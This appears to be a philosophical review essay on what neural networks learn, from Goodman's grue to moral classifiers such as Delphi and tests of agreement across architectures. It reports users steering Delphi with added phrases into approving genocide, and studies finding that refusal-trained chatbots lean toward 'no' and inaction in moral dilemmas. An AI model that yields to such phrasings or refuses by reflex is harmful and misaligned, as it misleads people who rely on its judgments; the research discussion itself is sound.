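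The case for neurons is also unsettled. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in the parts of a model studied raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 for each word or word fragment, compared with 14,000 for the smallest. A full account of one prediction could therefore be enormous even if each neuron were easy to describe. The best description may also vary within a network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the running total that layers pass to one another, but not in the neurons.

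### Whether a privileged description would answer Goodman

If neurons are the right units, engineers have an advantage over historians of language. Dorst doubted that anyone could tell from past uses of "green" whether speakers meant green or grue. With the gemstone network, engineers can set the time bit to "not examined before *t*" and see how each neuron responds.

That would identify the predicate a network uses, but not show that the predicate is projectible. A network trained on suitable labels could have a neuron that responds only to "grue". The number of jobs we count for a neuron also depends on our vocabulary. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would say that a neuron for "green" has two jobs, detecting grue things before *t* and bleen things afterwards. Cammarata accepts that such counts depend on what one regards as a single concept, as do Tigges and colleagues, although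 they were thinking of cases like related idioms in two languages.

Tigges and colleagues therefore describe neurons mainly by their role in the network's computation. This avoids some arbitrary choices, but not the choice between green and grue. The two encodings of the gemstones produce the same network, so the neurons and their roles are also the same. A neuron that detects green stones under one encoding detects grue stones under the other. The difference lies in the sensors that turn stones into numbers, so studying the neurons alone would not reveal it.

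## What moral judgment classifiers project

Guarini's network sorted a few hundred cases in which Jack or Jill killed someone or let someone die. Since 2020, researchers have trained much larger networks on people's judgments of everyday acts. These networks match people's verdicts on most new cases of the same sort, but small changes in wording can reverse their outputs. Identifying which outputs are mistakes is harder, because researchers can check them only against more human verdicts.

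### The ETHICS benchmark

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and commonsense morality. The commonsense part contains about 21,000 first-person stories, and a network has to predict whether the narrator clearly should not have acted that way. Paid workers wrote the short stories, some with a narrator who does something clearly wrong and some without. The long stories came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues kept only long stories with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement, and avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing.

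They tested each network on ordinary held-back examples and on a "Hard Test", which they had filtered to reduce superficial cues. On the commonsense stories, where guessing would score 50%, the results included these:

| Model | Ordinary test | Hard Test |
|---|---|---|
| Word averaging (ignores word order) | 62.9% | 44.0% |
| BERT-base | 86.5% | 48.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-3 | 73.3% | 66.0% |

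RoBERTa lost 27 points on the Hard Test, while GPT-3 lost only 7. Hendrycks and colleagues had fine-tuned RoBERTa on the training stories but gave GPT-3 just a few examples in its prompt, so GPT-3 had little chance to pick up quirks of the dataset. This suggests that part of RoBERTa's score on the ordinary test came from such quirks. But the Hard Test may exaggerate the difference, because a filter that relied on networks like RoBERTa would make the test especially hard for RoBERTa.

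Researchers trained networks to score how pleasant a situation is, as a measure of well-being. One of the networks, RoBERTa, gave "My cup is half full" a score of 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" a score of −1.7, although both sentences describe the same cup. It also scored winning $100,000 above winning $101,000, and the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident.

### Delphi and its critics

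In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online, where anyone could type in an act and get a verdict. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the first paper about the system, describes a training set of 1.7 million judgments that crowdworkers had made for earlier datasets, including ETHICS. In a later paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report that Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of new examples, while GPT-4, given no examples, matched 79.5%. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the data, so the language model it was built on must already have had much of what the task needed.

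Delphi's verdicts also changed with context. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations of varying complexity to test this. Adding context always moved Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's, and by a matching amount in 74.5% of cases.

Users soon found phrases that changed Delphi's judgments too easily. According to The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021), adding "if it makes everyone happy" could make Delphi approve of any immoral act, including genocide. Adding "without apologizing" to "making pancakes" made Delphi classify the act as rude. Delphi labeled "having an abortion" as "okay" but "aborting a baby" as "murder".

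Delphi's success with the bear and its failure with genocide may have the same cause. Jiang and colleagues note that the training data contained too few trade-offs between costs and benefits, such as "mass genocide for greater good". The rules "an important purpose excuses an act" and "a purpose excuses an act if it outweighs the harm" lead to the same judgments about ordinary acts, which do limited harm, but to different judgments about genocide. Delphi seems to have learned something closer to the first rule.

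Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave Delphi questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's morals. Delphi's answers mostly resembled those of young, liberal, educated Westerners, who had supplied most of the labels. But it disagreed both with the claim that an action that follows society's traditions can never be wrong and with the claim that such an action may be wrong. It judged 11 of 16 mere breaches of convention to be wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. It also condemned all five of a set of disgusting but harmless acts, such as a family eating its dog after a car killed it, although people with similar questionnaire answers tend to excuse them. These errors suggest that Delphi had learned a predicate closer to "people would frown on this" than to "wrong".

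Critics blamed the labels. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) point out that Delphi's output for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", which is health advice, not a moral judgment. They also object to treating an average of opinions as correct. When Francis Galton averaged people's guesses at the weight of an ox, the result was close to the truth, but the ox had a weight that anyone could check. Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat morality the same way. In parts of Europe, for example, most people may hold prejudices against Roma, and a network trained on their verdicts could inherit these. In a revised version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), Talat and colleagues add that such a network can at best mimic a specific population at a specific time, and that people should consider it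 "unsafe at any accuracy".

Jiang and colleagues accept much of this. They describe Delphi as a model of the judgments of mainly white, educated American crowdworkers, and say it is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. They included conventions deliberately, citing psychologists who deny that moral and conventional norms can be coherently distinguished. If those psychologists are right, the ketchup verdict is less confused than it looks, though people still rated such breaches as hardly wrong.

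Delphi's developers also argue that general principles can correct what a network learns from examples, as in Rawls's reflective equilibrium. They tested whether Delphi would affirm 38 human rights for 213 social groups. It failed in 1.3% of cases, and in 0.2% when they changed "have the right" to "should have the right". After they also trained Delphi on people's corrections of its answers to users' queries, these rates fell to 0.7% and 0.1%. Combining Delphi with explicit rules such as "do not kill" improved its accuracy on morally extreme queries by 3.7% but reduced it on ordinary ones by 2.0%. These improvements depended on people deciding which answers needed correcting and which rules to add.

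### Two rules for the same sentences

Delphi's verdict on pancakes looks like the result of a shortcut. A small example shows how a network could acquire one. Suppose that engineers train a network on four sentences:

| Sentence | Harm? | "Without telling"? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| I read my sister's diary without telling her. | Yes | Yes | Wrong |
| I sold my flatmate's bike without telling him. | Yes | Yes | Wrong |
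| I cooked dinner for my sister. | No | No | Not wrong |
| I repaired my flatmate's bike. | No | No | Not wrong |

The rules "wrong if it harms someone" and "wrong if it contains 'without telling'" both fit all four sentences, but only the second classifies "I planned a surprise party for my sister without telling her" as wrong.

Let *h* be 1 for harm and −1 for no harm, and let *p* be 1 if the phrase is present and −1 if it is absent. A network can detect the phrase from the words alone, but to detect harm it needs to know something about diaries and parties. Suppose the phrase therefore produces a signal twice as strong, so that the network's output is

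*w*₁*h* + *w*₂(2*p*)

and the engineers train it to give 1 for "wrong" and −1 for "not wrong". If both weights start at zero, *w*₂ grows twice as fast as *w*₁, because its input is twice as large. Training stops when *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 1, which gives *w*₁ = 0.2 and *w*₂ = 0.4. For the surprise party, *h* is −1 and *p* is 1, so the output is −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6, and the network classes the party as wrong.

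If the two signals were equally strong, the output would be 0. If pretraining had made harm the stronger signal by the same factor, the output would be −0.6 and the network would classify the party correctly. Engineers could also correct the mistake by adding the party to the training set, much as ETHICS includes pairs of similar sentences with different labels. However, other phrases might still accompany harm in the training set. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) tests for the same problem in language models by measuring whether they generalise deep values, such as Ross's duties of fidelity and justice, or shallow preferences.

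Looking inside a network does not necessarily show which rule it has learned. *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Value in Large Language Models* (2024) uses contrasting sentences to study how language models represent commonsense morality and other values. In one pair, the narrator either exposes the truth about an employee or covers it up. A pattern of internal activity that separates such sentences might represent wrongness or the unpleasant tone of "covered up".

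Control tasks can help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could check whether the same pattern also separates "half full" from "half empty", which differ in tone but not in moral content. They could also train an equally powerful readout on arbitrary labels. If that readout did just as well, success with the moral labels would show little about the network. Even a pattern that passed both controls might represent "people would frown on this".

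### Wording effects in later language models

Later language models avoid many of Delphi's cruder failures. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, quotes the psychologist Maximilian Maier on a study in which people rated such models' moral advice slightly above that of an expert ethicist. But Maier and two co-authors found subtler failures.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices. The models favoured inaction much more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. A second experiment, with 474 new participants, reworded the dilemmas so that the same choice sometimes required a "yes" and sometimes a "no". For example,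 an employee could be asked "Do you report it?" or "Do you keep quiet?" People's choices stayed fairly stable, but the models tended to answer "no" to either wording. An earlier version of the paper names GPT-4o as an exception. Both biases also appeared in everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

A final experiment compared versions of Llama to find the source of the biases. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot had both. The version that had only been pretrained had neither, and nor did one fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and "no" is usually a good answer to such a request. A tendency to say "no" and an ability to recognise harm would therefore fit many of the same training examples, as the two rules about "without telling" do. This may explain why the chatbot had a bias that the pretrained model lacked.

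Other researchers doubt that results like these reveal much about moral judgment. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' choices. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral preferences, which depended on how researchers had presented the options, do not hold up. Huang (2026) argues in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* that the yes-no bias involves no shift in moral judgment.

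If Huang is right, a model could have a stable moral concept but report it unreliably. The unreliability would still matter to someone who acts on the answer, but a changed answer would be weak evidence about which moral predicate the model has learned, unless researchers also vary the order and format of the answers. The models in Cheung's experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so the biases may differ in size in current models. Huang's July 2026 paper shows that their cause is still in dispute.

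### Competence and imitation

Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues propose a more general way to test models in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026). They distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate, and it is competent if it produces them *because of* morally relevant considerations. In the example about the diary and the bike, a network that follows either rule performs perfectly on the training sentences, but only one that responds to harm could be competent.

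Haas and colleagues use the term "facsimile problem" for the difficulty of telling whether a model has moral competence or has only learned to imitate the products of moral reasoning, including the explanations. They recommend combining adversarial tests, which try to expose imitation, with confirmatory tests, which look for positive evidence of competence. An article from UAB, a co-author's university, gives organ transplant allocation as an example of a decision where people would need such evidence before relying on a model.

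Many existing tests are poorly suited to this. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises the usual scenarios for making the morally relevant features obvious, so that a model does not have to find them. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 evaluations from 2020 to 2025 and objects that researchers focus mainly on whether models match human verdicts. It argues that there is no definitive moral ground truth to match, and favours assessing whether a model's reasoning is reasonable and consistent.

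The proposal from Haas and colleagues improves on counting correct verdicts, but testers still have to decide which considerations are morally relevant. A utilitarian and a follower of Ross could disagree about whether a model has failed if it ignores a debt of gratitude. Haas and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty by listing moral pluralism among the challenges that a good set of tests must meet.

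### Whether "gerrymandered" means more than "unlike us"

When a network mistakes water for a ship, people can check its rule by inspecting a ship in dry dock, which is a ship however people label it. But when a network classifies an act as wrong, there may be nothing to inspect except what people say about the act. Calling the network's rule gerrymandered could then mean only that it departs from the labellers' verdicts on new cases.

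That would be an unattractive standard. If a network trained on slave owners' verdicts classified slavery as wrong, this would be an error to correct, judged by the labels. Labels also vary between communities and over time. Indian annotators agreed with 93.9% of the commonsense labels in ETHICS, and the data don't show who was right about the other 6.1%. Fraser and colleagues report that Delphi's verdict on "aborting a baby" changed from "It's murder" to "It's acceptable" after an update. Americans disagree about which verdict was wrong.

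The best reply relies on changes that all parties consider irrelevant. People who disagree about abortion or duties of gratitude can still agree that it makes no moral difference whether an option is called "Case 1" or "(A)", or which answer comes first. Suppose they agree that ten descriptions of an act are morally equivalent, and a network classifies seven as wrong and three as not wrong. Three outputs are mistaken if the act is wrong, and seven are if it isn't. So at least three of the ten outputs are mistaken by any standard that treats the descriptions as equivalent, and nobody needs to know the correct verdict to establish this.

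People's own verdicts can also fail this test, so "gerrymandered" means more than "unlike us". If labellers condemned an act under one description and excused it under another that they accepted as equivalent, a network that copied them perfectly would learn a defective rule. Unlike a search for features that predict "wrong" equally well in several countries, the test works for people with different moral standards, as long as they agree that certain differences don't matter.

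The test requires care because some apparent rewordings change the moral question. An employee can consistently say that they have no duty to report a practice and no duty to keep quiet about it, so answering "no" to both questions is a contradiction only if the questions are about what the employee will do. "Poor people have the right to own property" may be a claim about existing law, while "should have" makes it a claim about what the law ought to be. Opponents of abortion would deny that "having an abortion" and "aborting a baby" are neutral descriptions of the same act. The models' preference for inaction is harder to condemn than their preference for "no", because according to many moral theories, causing harm is worse than allowing it.

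A more serious limit is that a consistent rule can still be terrible. A network that classified every act as permissible would always be consistent. A network that had learned from the society of "noble" and "base" people that only the noble deserve to own land would also be consistent if it gave the same verdict however anyone phrased the case. Its critics would like to test it by changing a person's birth and keeping everything else the same, but the nobles would not accept that birth is irrelevant. Consulting more people does not help, because each additional party can only shorten the list of changes that everyone considers irrelevant.

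## Whether agreement across architectures would make a moral concept objective

People who call a learned moral concept objective may mean either that networks of different designs all learn it (architecture-independence) or that it tracks facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, conventions or responses (stance-independence). Neither property implies the other. Researchers can test for architecture-independence by training such networks, but stance-independence concerns what the networks have learned about.

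| | Stance-independent | Not stance-independent |
|---|---|---|
| Networks of different designs all learn it | Which of two objects is larger | Rules of etiquette |
| Some designs fail to learn it | Whether a long string of bits has an odd number of ones | An artifact of how one design processes images |

Any competent image network learns to tell which of two objects is larger, a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. But agreement across architectures doesn't by itself show that a concept is objective in this way, since any language model trained on enough human text also learns that guests should wait for their host before eating, which is true only by convention.

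Whether a bit string has an odd number of ones is purely a matter of arithmetic, but it is hard to learn from examples. Someone who knows 99 of 100 random bits still has only an even chance of guessing the answer, so a network whose rule leaves out even one bit does no better than chance. Teney and colleagues tested networks on sums with remainders and found that ReLU networks failed on new cases when the divisor was small, while some networks with other activation functions succeeded. Judging whether the number of ones is odd is the same kind of task, with a divisor of 2.

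To illustrate the artifact, suppose one design shrinks every photograph before classifying it, which blurs fine stripes so that the network classifies them as fur. Which shirts "look furry" then depends on how that design responds, so the concept has neither kind of objectivity, provided that a network's outputs count as responses.

Whether every network classifies the same acts as wrong therefore doesn't settle whether "wrong" is objective, since it might be conventional like etiquette even if they all agree, or objective like the bit string even if they don't.

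### How similar networks are inside

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), the best-known case for agreement among networks, proposes that networks trained on different data, for different tasks, are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, so researchers can measure which inputs it places close together. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, Huh and colleagues found the ten pictures that an image network placed nearest to it and the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to its caption. Their score is the average share of the ten that match, so it is 1 if the two networks always agree and about 0.01 if they are unrelated.

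Better language models matched image networks more closely, though the highest score was only 0.16. Among 78 image networks, those that could do more tasks also resembled one another more.

Huh and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument for an idealised world of separate events. Certain networks learn to measure the similarity of two events *a* and *b* by

log [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)) ]

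where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that the two occur close together. If each occurs 10% of the time and they occur together 5% of the time, the ratio is 5, which makes them quite similar. Renaming the events one for one leaves these probabilities unchanged, so networks that receive pictures and networks that receive words should end up with the same similarities. Recording grue in place of colour is also such a renaming, so the measure does not depend on vocabulary. But it covers only events that have occurred often enough for a network to estimate their probabilities. Before *t*, no stone from after *t* has occurred, so the data give no value for its similarity to an old one.

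The argument also requires pictures and words to carry the same information, and Huh and colleagues grant that no image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Moral concepts have the same problem, because a photograph of someone riding off on a bicycle doesn't show whether they stole it.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) have since shown, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that some similarity scores rise merely because networks get larger. Larger networks can represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which produces more similarity by chance, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions many times to find a threshold τ that scores for unrelated pairs rarely exceed. A raw score *s* above τ becomes (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), and anything lower becomes 0. After correction, the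 correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to image networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the pairwise similarities at once, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. They conclude that networks increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart inputs are.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) then enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million. The nearest-neighbour score for one image network and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Both may match a car with the only other car in a small collection, but in a large one the image network may find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make.

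Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply to both criticisms in *From Plato to Aristotle*. The ten nearest neighbours lie much closer in a larger collection, so the enlarged test is stricter, which explains at least part of the fall. They also argue that Gröger's correction can remove a trend because of how it treats the best match over many layers, so whether the networks agree about distances remains open. But the stricter test can't fully explain Koepke's result, because pairs of image networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections. Networks trained on pictures and networks trained on words seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently. The details matter most for a moral concept, because almost everyone can already tell theft from kindness.

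Similarity may also have little to do with learning. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. Untrained networks with random weights were more alike (0.864 on CKA) than trained ones (0.612). Except in mathematics, trained models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong than on problems that most got right. The exact values deserve some caution because these are ordinary CKA scores, which Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated for large networks, but a high score clearly doesn't require that networks have discovered anything.

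Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that even perfect similarity between networks would not settle what they represent. They cite the philosopher Jerry Fodor's problem: if a horse in bad light triggers the same internal state as a dog, correlation alone does not make that state represent dogs rather than "dogs or badly lit horses". Two networks could likewise share a pattern that fits "wrong" and "people would frown on this" equally well. Landau and Keren suggest looking at how the rest of the network uses the pattern, which might show which concept it represents if the network ever has to treat the two differently.

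### Agreement on moral verdicts

Language models from different companies agree on most moral questions that researchers have put to them. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave people and models 500 short items from the ETHICS benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with one another 91.2% of the time on average, while the human annotators agreed 88.1% of the time. Each model matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of items.

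The models also agreed with one another more than people did about the reasons for a verdict, and by a wider margin. When annotators judged an everyday act wrong, they chose one or more of ten principles, such as harm, honesty or gratitude. The overlap between two annotators is the number of principles both chose divided by the number either chose. If one picks harm and honesty and the other picks harm and gratitude, the overlap is 1/3.

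| Pairs compared | Average overlap in reasons |
|---|---|
| Two models | 0.687 |
| Two people | 0.420 |
| A person and a model | 0.350 |

The models resemble one another more than they resemble the people whose judgments they are supposed to have learned. This pattern is suggestive, but only five people took part, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict.

Agreement is much weaker on hard cases. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 scenarios to models from five companies and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.78 overall. All five models gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios, and alpha was 0.08 on the other 21. Madur picked out those 21 because the models disagreed on them, so a low alpha was almost guaranteed. It is more informative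 that most of them are cases moral philosophers already dispute. The models agree where human writers agree, as one would expect if they had learned from what those writers wrote.

Other results are mixed. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found the models' moral reasoning broadly similar, but warned that famous dilemmas may prompt well-rehearsed summaries. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) used a questionnaire about values such as loyalty and fairness. He found that models differ from one another and from Americans, and that these differences grow as models become more capable. These findings are compatible with Machidon's, because two models can both condemn a theft while giving different weight to loyalty. The difference will show only when loyalty conflicts with something else.

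There is less evidence about how models represent morality internally. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found a similar structure in three models, with separate directions for different moral concerns that all share a component. One of the models differs in design, using only part of its network for each word, but all three come from the same developer, the Allen Institute for AI.

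### Shared data and shared errors

Models could agree about morality because each has worked out which acts are wrong, or because they learned from much the same text and their makers trained them in similar ways. The verdicts alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because nobody has an answer key for moral questions. On factual questions, where answer keys exist, researchers can measure how much models agree when they are mistaken.

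*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

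Forecasts show the same thing. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters the figure is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. If *n* forecasters make errors of equal size with correlation *r*, averaging them is as good as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of such models would be worth more than 1/0.77, or 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1. If moral verdicts behave in the same way, a panel of language models that all condemn an act is hardly better evidence than one of them.

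Shared inputs can also produce agreement. If engineers gave every network grue and time instead of colour and time, all the designs that favour low-degree rules would project "grue", and someone who looked only at the networks would be impressed by their agreement. Language models also share inputs, since they all receive human words, in which people have already grouped acts into betrayals, favours and thefts.

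### Colour as a middle case

Some philosophers think moral judgments can be objective without being stance-independent. In their introduction to a collection on companions-in-guilt arguments, Cowie and Rowland describe an influential version of this view that compares moral properties with colours. It treats colours as *response-dependent*, meaning that what it is to be green depends partly on how things affect perceivers like us. On a simple definition, something is green if it would look green to people with ordinary eyesight in daylight. An emerald looks almost black under a red lamp, but a jeweller who calls it black for that reason is mistaken. McDowell argued that values are also "not brutely there", but that they do not depend on what any particular person feels.

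This kind of objectivity doesn't need agreement across designs. Birds with an extra colour receptor would sort some feathers differently than humans do, but that does not make human judgments of colour arbitrary. Agreement among networks also would not show that a property is independent of people. Huh and colleagues found that networks trained only on text arrange colour words roughly as human vision arranges colours. The networks must have learned this arrangement from text written by people who can see.

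Simon Blackburn and Crispin Wright objected to comparing moral properties with colours. As Cowie and Rowland explain, one obvious difference is that moral properties are normative and colours are not. Once we know that a stone looks green to ordinary people in daylight, we have no further question about its colour, but we can know that ordinary people would condemn an act and still ask whether they would be right to.

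A learned moral concept could have this middle kind of objectivity, but only after someone specifies whose responses count and under what conditions. The network's own responses are a poor choice, because "wrong" would then mean whatever that design classifies as wrong when it is running normally, and nobody would have a reason to care about that classification. The labellers' responses are a better choice, because the network could then make mistakes. For example, it might copy a verdict that a tired labeller gave after misreading a story and would reject the next morning.

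"Ordinary eyesight" is easy to specify for colour because most people sort stones the same way. In the imaginary society that divides people into "noble" and "base", the ordinary response is to deny land to the base, so a network that did the same would be correct by that standard. A defender could appeal instead to what people would say if they were well informed and impartial. But the nobles might insist that an impartial judge takes birth into account. To rule this out, the defender must say what impartiality requires, which is a moral question.

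### What a better study would need

Suppose only one architecture learned a certain moral concept. Engineers could still use it to predict the labellers' verdicts and could call some of its outputs mistaken by the labellers' standards. They could not treat its classification of a disputed act as evidence about the act, because a different architecture would have classified the act differently after the same training. Agreement across architectures would remove this objection, just as agreement between methods helps to rule out an artifact. But the agreement could still come from shared training data, so a useful study would have to vary the data as well as the architecture.

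Researchers have begun to build language models trained on much less of today's moral writing. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several whose training text ends at dates from 1875 to 1930. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) uses one trained on 260 billion words and word fragments from before 1930. The experimenters chose 12 moral questions that made sense both then and now, and asked people to predict the model's verdicts. Such models are helpful, but they are not independent of modern ones, because old books are full of moral judgments and shaped the writers whose work modern models are trained on.

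A stricter study would pretrain networks with several architectures on material that contains no moral verdicts, such as medical records, prices and simulations of people trading and sharing. Deleting words like "wrong" from ordinary text would not be enough, since loaded words like "murdered" would remain. The researchers would then fine-tune the networks on a small set of acts labelled by communities that disagree with each other, and test whether the networks still reach the same verdicts on new acts. If all the labels came from one community, agreement might only reflect that community's attitudes.

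Researchers should also choose the new acts, the measure of agreement and the threshold for success before seeing results. The dispute over Huh's hypothesis shows how much the conclusion can depend on the measure, and Madur's 21 scenarios show the problem with choosing cases afterwards. Testing untrained networks and networks trained on shuffled labels would show how much agreement arises without learning about the acts.

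Suppose the researchers judge in advance that success has a 60% chance if wrong acts share a natural pattern and a 20% chance if the labels reflect only local attitudes. Success would then triple the odds in favour of a pattern. The pattern might be that the acts cause suffering, which is a stance-independent fact about them. Someone who thinks morality is a matter of attitude could accept this and add that people in both communities happen to dislike suffering.
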